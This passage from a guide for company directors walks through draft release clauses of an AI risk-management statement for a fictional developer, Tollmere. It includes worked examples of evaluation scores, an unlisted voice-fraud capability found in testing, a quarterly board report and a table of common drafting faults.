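The weak point is the outside laboratory, which may hope for more work from Tollmere. The safety committee, not management, should choose it and receive its report unedited. Few companies offer anything like this. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve developers they assessed at 0% on committing not to interfere with outsiders' findings.

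> 4. The chief executive and the head of safety may together approve a release that meets clauses 2 and 3, unless clause 5 or 6 requires a vote. If a score is above a warning level, they must limit the relevant tasks to verified customers and tell the chair of the safety committee within one working day. A small update may rely on the laboratory's earlier report. An update is small if neither score exceeds the last fully tested model's by more than 5 points, and the update adds no new tools, kinds of user, or forms of input or output and weakens no safeguards.

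Most releases are small updates, and under this clause they don't go to directors. METR's template has a similar shortcut for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already assessed in full. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one, apart from a negligible margin of error, and staff must find no new way for it to cause harm.

If the baseline moved with each release, managers could get around the clause by releasing many small updates. Tollmere's rule therefore compares every update with the last fully tested model, so the updates can add only 5 points in total.

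> 5. The safety committee, three directors who are not employees, must vote before Tollmere releases its first model above a warning level or gives more people access to a restricted ability. It also settles disagreements between the chief executive and the head of safety about what a clause means. The full board must vote before Tollmere releases a model above a limit, makes any other exception, or publishes weights. A director who doesn't reply has not approved. While a vote is pending, management may give access to organisations on the committee's list of network defenders.

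The division follows the levels of approval set out earlier, which require the most votes for anything new or irreversible. The last sentence resembles an option in the UN guidelines that lets an organisation authorise staff in advance to exceed its risk appetite for a short time in a crisis, when delay could lead to deaths. The committee has to approve the list of defenders before anyone needs it, because a sales team could otherwise call a large customer a defender.

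> 6. If anyone finds that a model has an ability that no test in clause 2 measures and that could plausibly help cause ten deaths or $10 million of losses, Tollmere must not release the model until the safety committee votes to approve it. If customers already have the model, management must switch off that ability within 24 hours. The head of safety, the outside laboratory and the head of internal audit can each invoke this clause, and management can't overrule them. The committee's approval lasts until the next board meeting, where the board must add a criterion, extend the approval or withdraw it.

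Without a rule for unlisted risks, a model passes by default if nobody anticipated the danger it poses. JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office could build up a huge share of one market partly because no limit covered it. The Financial Stability Board tells bank supervisors to discuss with each firm any material risks that its framework doesn't adequately address. Nine of the twelve AI developers that Stelling and colleagues studied scored 10% or less on monitoring for new kinds of risk after release.

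The figures are lower than those in clause 1 because a first guess about an unstudied danger can easily be ten times too low. The clause also covers new routes to a danger the board has already listed. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* gives the example of models that can read very long documents. Even if such a model learned little biology in training, it might help with a biological weapon by using papers that someone feeds it, a risk that Tollmere's 400 questions would miss.

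The easiest way to avoid clause 6 is to classify a new danger as a type of one already listed and cite the existing test. A danger therefore counts as listed only if a test in clause 2 measures it. The clause could also cause needless delays, since one overcautious tester can hold up a launch, but the committee can clear a false alarm in two or three days, which seems acceptable.

> 7. This statement expires 28 weeks after the board approves it. After that, every release needs a vote of the full board until the board renews the statement. Nobody may loosen a criterion for a model once its final tests have begun.

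Two board meetings fall within 26 weeks, which leaves two weeks to spare if the second is delayed. Six months is not too short, because thresholds can change sooner. In August 2025, METR's template set a threshold for automated AI research at machine learning projects that take experts at least eight hours. By 18 November, METR had raised the threshold to 40 hours and had also raised the required level of security.

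Managers who dislike a limit will ask for a higher one at renewal. The UN guidelines sometimes allow an organisation to raise a limit after a breach, but not "simply to avoid having to take action". Before they vote, Tollmere's directors should see how the last two quarters' models would have fared under the proposed limits.

### A small update

In week 2, Tollmere wants to release version 4.1, which is better at spreadsheets. It answers 116 of the 400 biology questions (29%, with the upper end of the interval at 33%) and takes control of nine of the 100 networks (9%, with the upper end at 15%). Version 4, the last fully tested model, scored 28% and 8%. Nothing else about the product has changed.

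The chief executive and the head of safety approve the release that afternoon, relying on the laboratory's report on version 4. Directors first hear of it in the quarterly report. The test record shows three runs. One crashed after 40 networks, and staff kept the partial result.

If version 4.1 had come with a tool for operating a browser, it would not have been a small update, even with low scores. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* similarly tells developers to repeat the affected tests after a material change in training, design, tools or how they release the model.

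### A passing score with too wide a margin

Version 5, a new model, is ready in week 6. It takes over 24 of the 100 networks. That rate is below the 30% limit, but the upper end of the interval is 32%, so management can't release the model. Management can extend the test, ask the full board for an exception, or keep working on the model.

Management extends the test, which takes four days. To pass, version 5 may take over at most 78 of the 300 reserve networks. It takes over 69, bringing the total to 93 out of 400, or 23%, with an upper end of 27%. If it had taken over 79 or more, management would have had to go to the board or hold the model back.

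Allowing staff to extend the 100-network test once makes it easier for a dangerous model to pass. If a model's true success rate is exactly 30%, its chance of passing rises from about 3% to about 5%, which the board can accept. The chance would be considerably higher if staff could add ten networks at a time and stop at the first pass.

Version 5 is now below the limit but above the warning level of 20%, the first Tollmere model to fall in that range. The safety committee therefore has to vote. One member is travelling and doesn't reply. The other two approve the release two days later, with cyber tasks open only to verified customers. Tollmere sends everyone else's cyber requests to version 4.1, an arrangement METR's template also suggests.

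The biology score also deserves directors' attention. Its upper end was 39%, and four more correct answers would have taken it past the warning level. The next new model will probably cross that level, so the committee has time before then to ask whether the safeguards for it are ready.

### An ability that no clause mentions

Tollmere Voice, due in week 10, can hold phone conversations. Its upper ends are 36% for biology and 17% for cyber, both below the warning levels. During open-ended testing, the outside laboratory has the model call 40 volunteers and pose as their bank's security desk. Eleven of them read out the passcode to a dummy account. Human callers using the same script get passcodes from three of another 40 volunteers.

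A sales manager argues that fraud is a cybercrime and that the model has passed the cyber test. But that test measures the model's ability to break into networks, so fraud is still an unlisted danger, and the laboratory invokes clause 6.

The losses could plausibly reach $10 million. If criminals took $2,000 from each victim, they would need 5,000 victims, or about 18,000 calls at the rate in the trial. Real customers might be ten times as suspicious as the volunteers, but software can make the 180,000 calls that would then be needed. The trial is too small to measure the model's advantage precisely, but clause 6 doesn't require a precise measurement, because its purpose is to refer the question to someone who isn't selling the product.

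The chief executive tells the committee that competitors already sell voice models that could do the same. The committee may consider this, though management could not have relied on it. All three members vote to release Tollmere Voice for dictation and reading aloud, with outgoing calls blocked until the board meets.

The board then needs a criterion. METR's template lists safeguards for harmful manipulation but leaves the definition of the risk tier as an ellipsis for each company to fill in. Tollmere could start from the laboratory's trial and require that the model obtain no more passcodes than human callers do, with several hundred people in each group.

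Tollmere's directors could have anticipated this. When Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 models in 2025, most crossed its yellow line for persuasion and manipulation. Statements often omit a danger that was already known because the board chose a short list.

### What the board sees after thirteen weeks

The quarterly report fits on a page. The percentages are the upper ends of the intervals.

| Release | Biology (warning 40%, limit 50%) | Cyber (warning 20%, limit 30%) | Test runs started / reported | Approved by |
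| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Version 4.1, small update, week 2 | 33% | 15% | 3 / 3 | Management |
| Version 5, new model, week 6 | 39% | 32%, then 27% after the extension | 3 / 3 | Committee, 2–0 |
| Tollmere Voice, week 10 | 36% | 17% | 2 / 2 | Committee, 3–0, without outgoing calls |
| Three other small updates | 34% at most | 16% at most | 7 / 7 | Management |

| Subject | Position | What the board must do |
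| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall risk (ceiling 0.004 events a year) | 0.0048. Staff detected three serious biological attempts and nine cyber attempts, against an assumed five of each. | Decide whether to act now |
| Unlisted risks | Telephone fraud with Tollmere Voice | Add a criterion, extend the committee's approval or withdraw it |
| Exceptions and disagreements | None | Nothing |
| Tests | No changes. Staff will replace the reserve networks by week 17. | Nothing |
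| Internal audit | The number of test runs matches the computer logs | Nothing |
| Expiry | 15 weeks from now | Plan the renewal |

The company is over its ceiling even though no release broke a limit. At the assumed rates, 12 biological attempts and 36 cyber attempts a year give an expected 0.0012 + 0.0036 = 0.0048 severe events. The cyber count could be bad luck, since a true average of five attempts a quarter would still produce nine or more in about 7% of quarters. But staff count only the attempts they detect, so the actual number of attempts is probably higher.

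The directors could wait another quarter, tighten the safeguards, restrict access or pay for more testing. The estimate uses the highest success rate consistent with the laboratory's results. With 360 failed campaigns per danger instead of 300, that rate would drop from 1% to about 0.83%, just enough to bring the total back to 0.004. Lowering the estimate this way would be legitimate, since the board would know more about the safeguards. But the safeguards would be no stronger, and a director might reasonably want a larger margin.

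The UN guidelines describe an agency whose reports give each major risk its own page. The page names the risk's owner and sets out its causes and effects, new measures against it, and indicators with thresholds. Tollmere reports by release because its managers make decisions that way, but it should also name each risk's owner so that directors know whom to ask when the cyber figure rises.

### Faults a director can find by reading the draft

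A director can find most of the faults in a draft without technical knowledge. The examples below are invented unless the text attributes them to a company.

| Fault | How it reads | What to ask for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The criterion names no test | "The model poses no serious biological risk" | The test, its version and the score |
| The people it restricts decide whether they have met it | "Management is satisfied that safeguards are adequate" | A measured result, or a judge who doesn't run the launch |
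| It permits an action that it should require | "We may pause the release" | "Must", and the name of the person who has to do it |
| It sets no deadline | "Staff will report breaches promptly" | A number of hours and a recipient |
| The comparison moves | "No more dangerous than models on the market" | A baseline with a fixed date |
| Missing evidence counts as a pass | "No test has shown this ability" | A ban on releasing an untested model |
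| The safeguards come later | "We will develop suitable protections" | The protections, before a model needs them |
| The list of dangers is closed | Two or three dangers and nothing else | A default rule for the rest |
| Nobody adds up the releases | Limits on each model only | A ceiling for all models together |
| It never expires | "The board will review this policy regularly" | A date, and what happens if the board misses it |

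Several of these faults are common in published frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to decisions as important as pausing development. Under xAI's framework, the company "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" in some circumstances, but it doesn't have to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) summarises a company framework under which a model with an identified risk goes only to authorised users or stays unreleased until it has more safeguards, "depending on use case". A director should ask who chooses between restricting access and delaying release.

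After several rounds of revision, the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI still sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority to decide, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

Reading each number aloud also helps catch mistakes. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* includes a fictional clause that requires a certain level of security once a model scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, to keep "the risk of causing economic damages below $500M below 1% per year". As printed, the clause limits the chance of losses below $500 million but not of larger ones. It was presumably meant to limit the chance of damage above $500 million.

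Tollmere's draft leaves three terms vague. Clause 1 depends on the number of "serious attempts" but doesn't define one, and the staff who count them work for a company that benefits from a low count. Clause 4 limits some tasks to "verified customers" without specifying what Tollmere has to verify, so a valid credit card might be enough. The board could define each of these terms in a sentence. "Plausibly" in clause 6 is harder to replace, because nobody can write a test for a danger that nobody has thought of, so the draft lets any one of three people decide, two of whom don't report to the chief executive.
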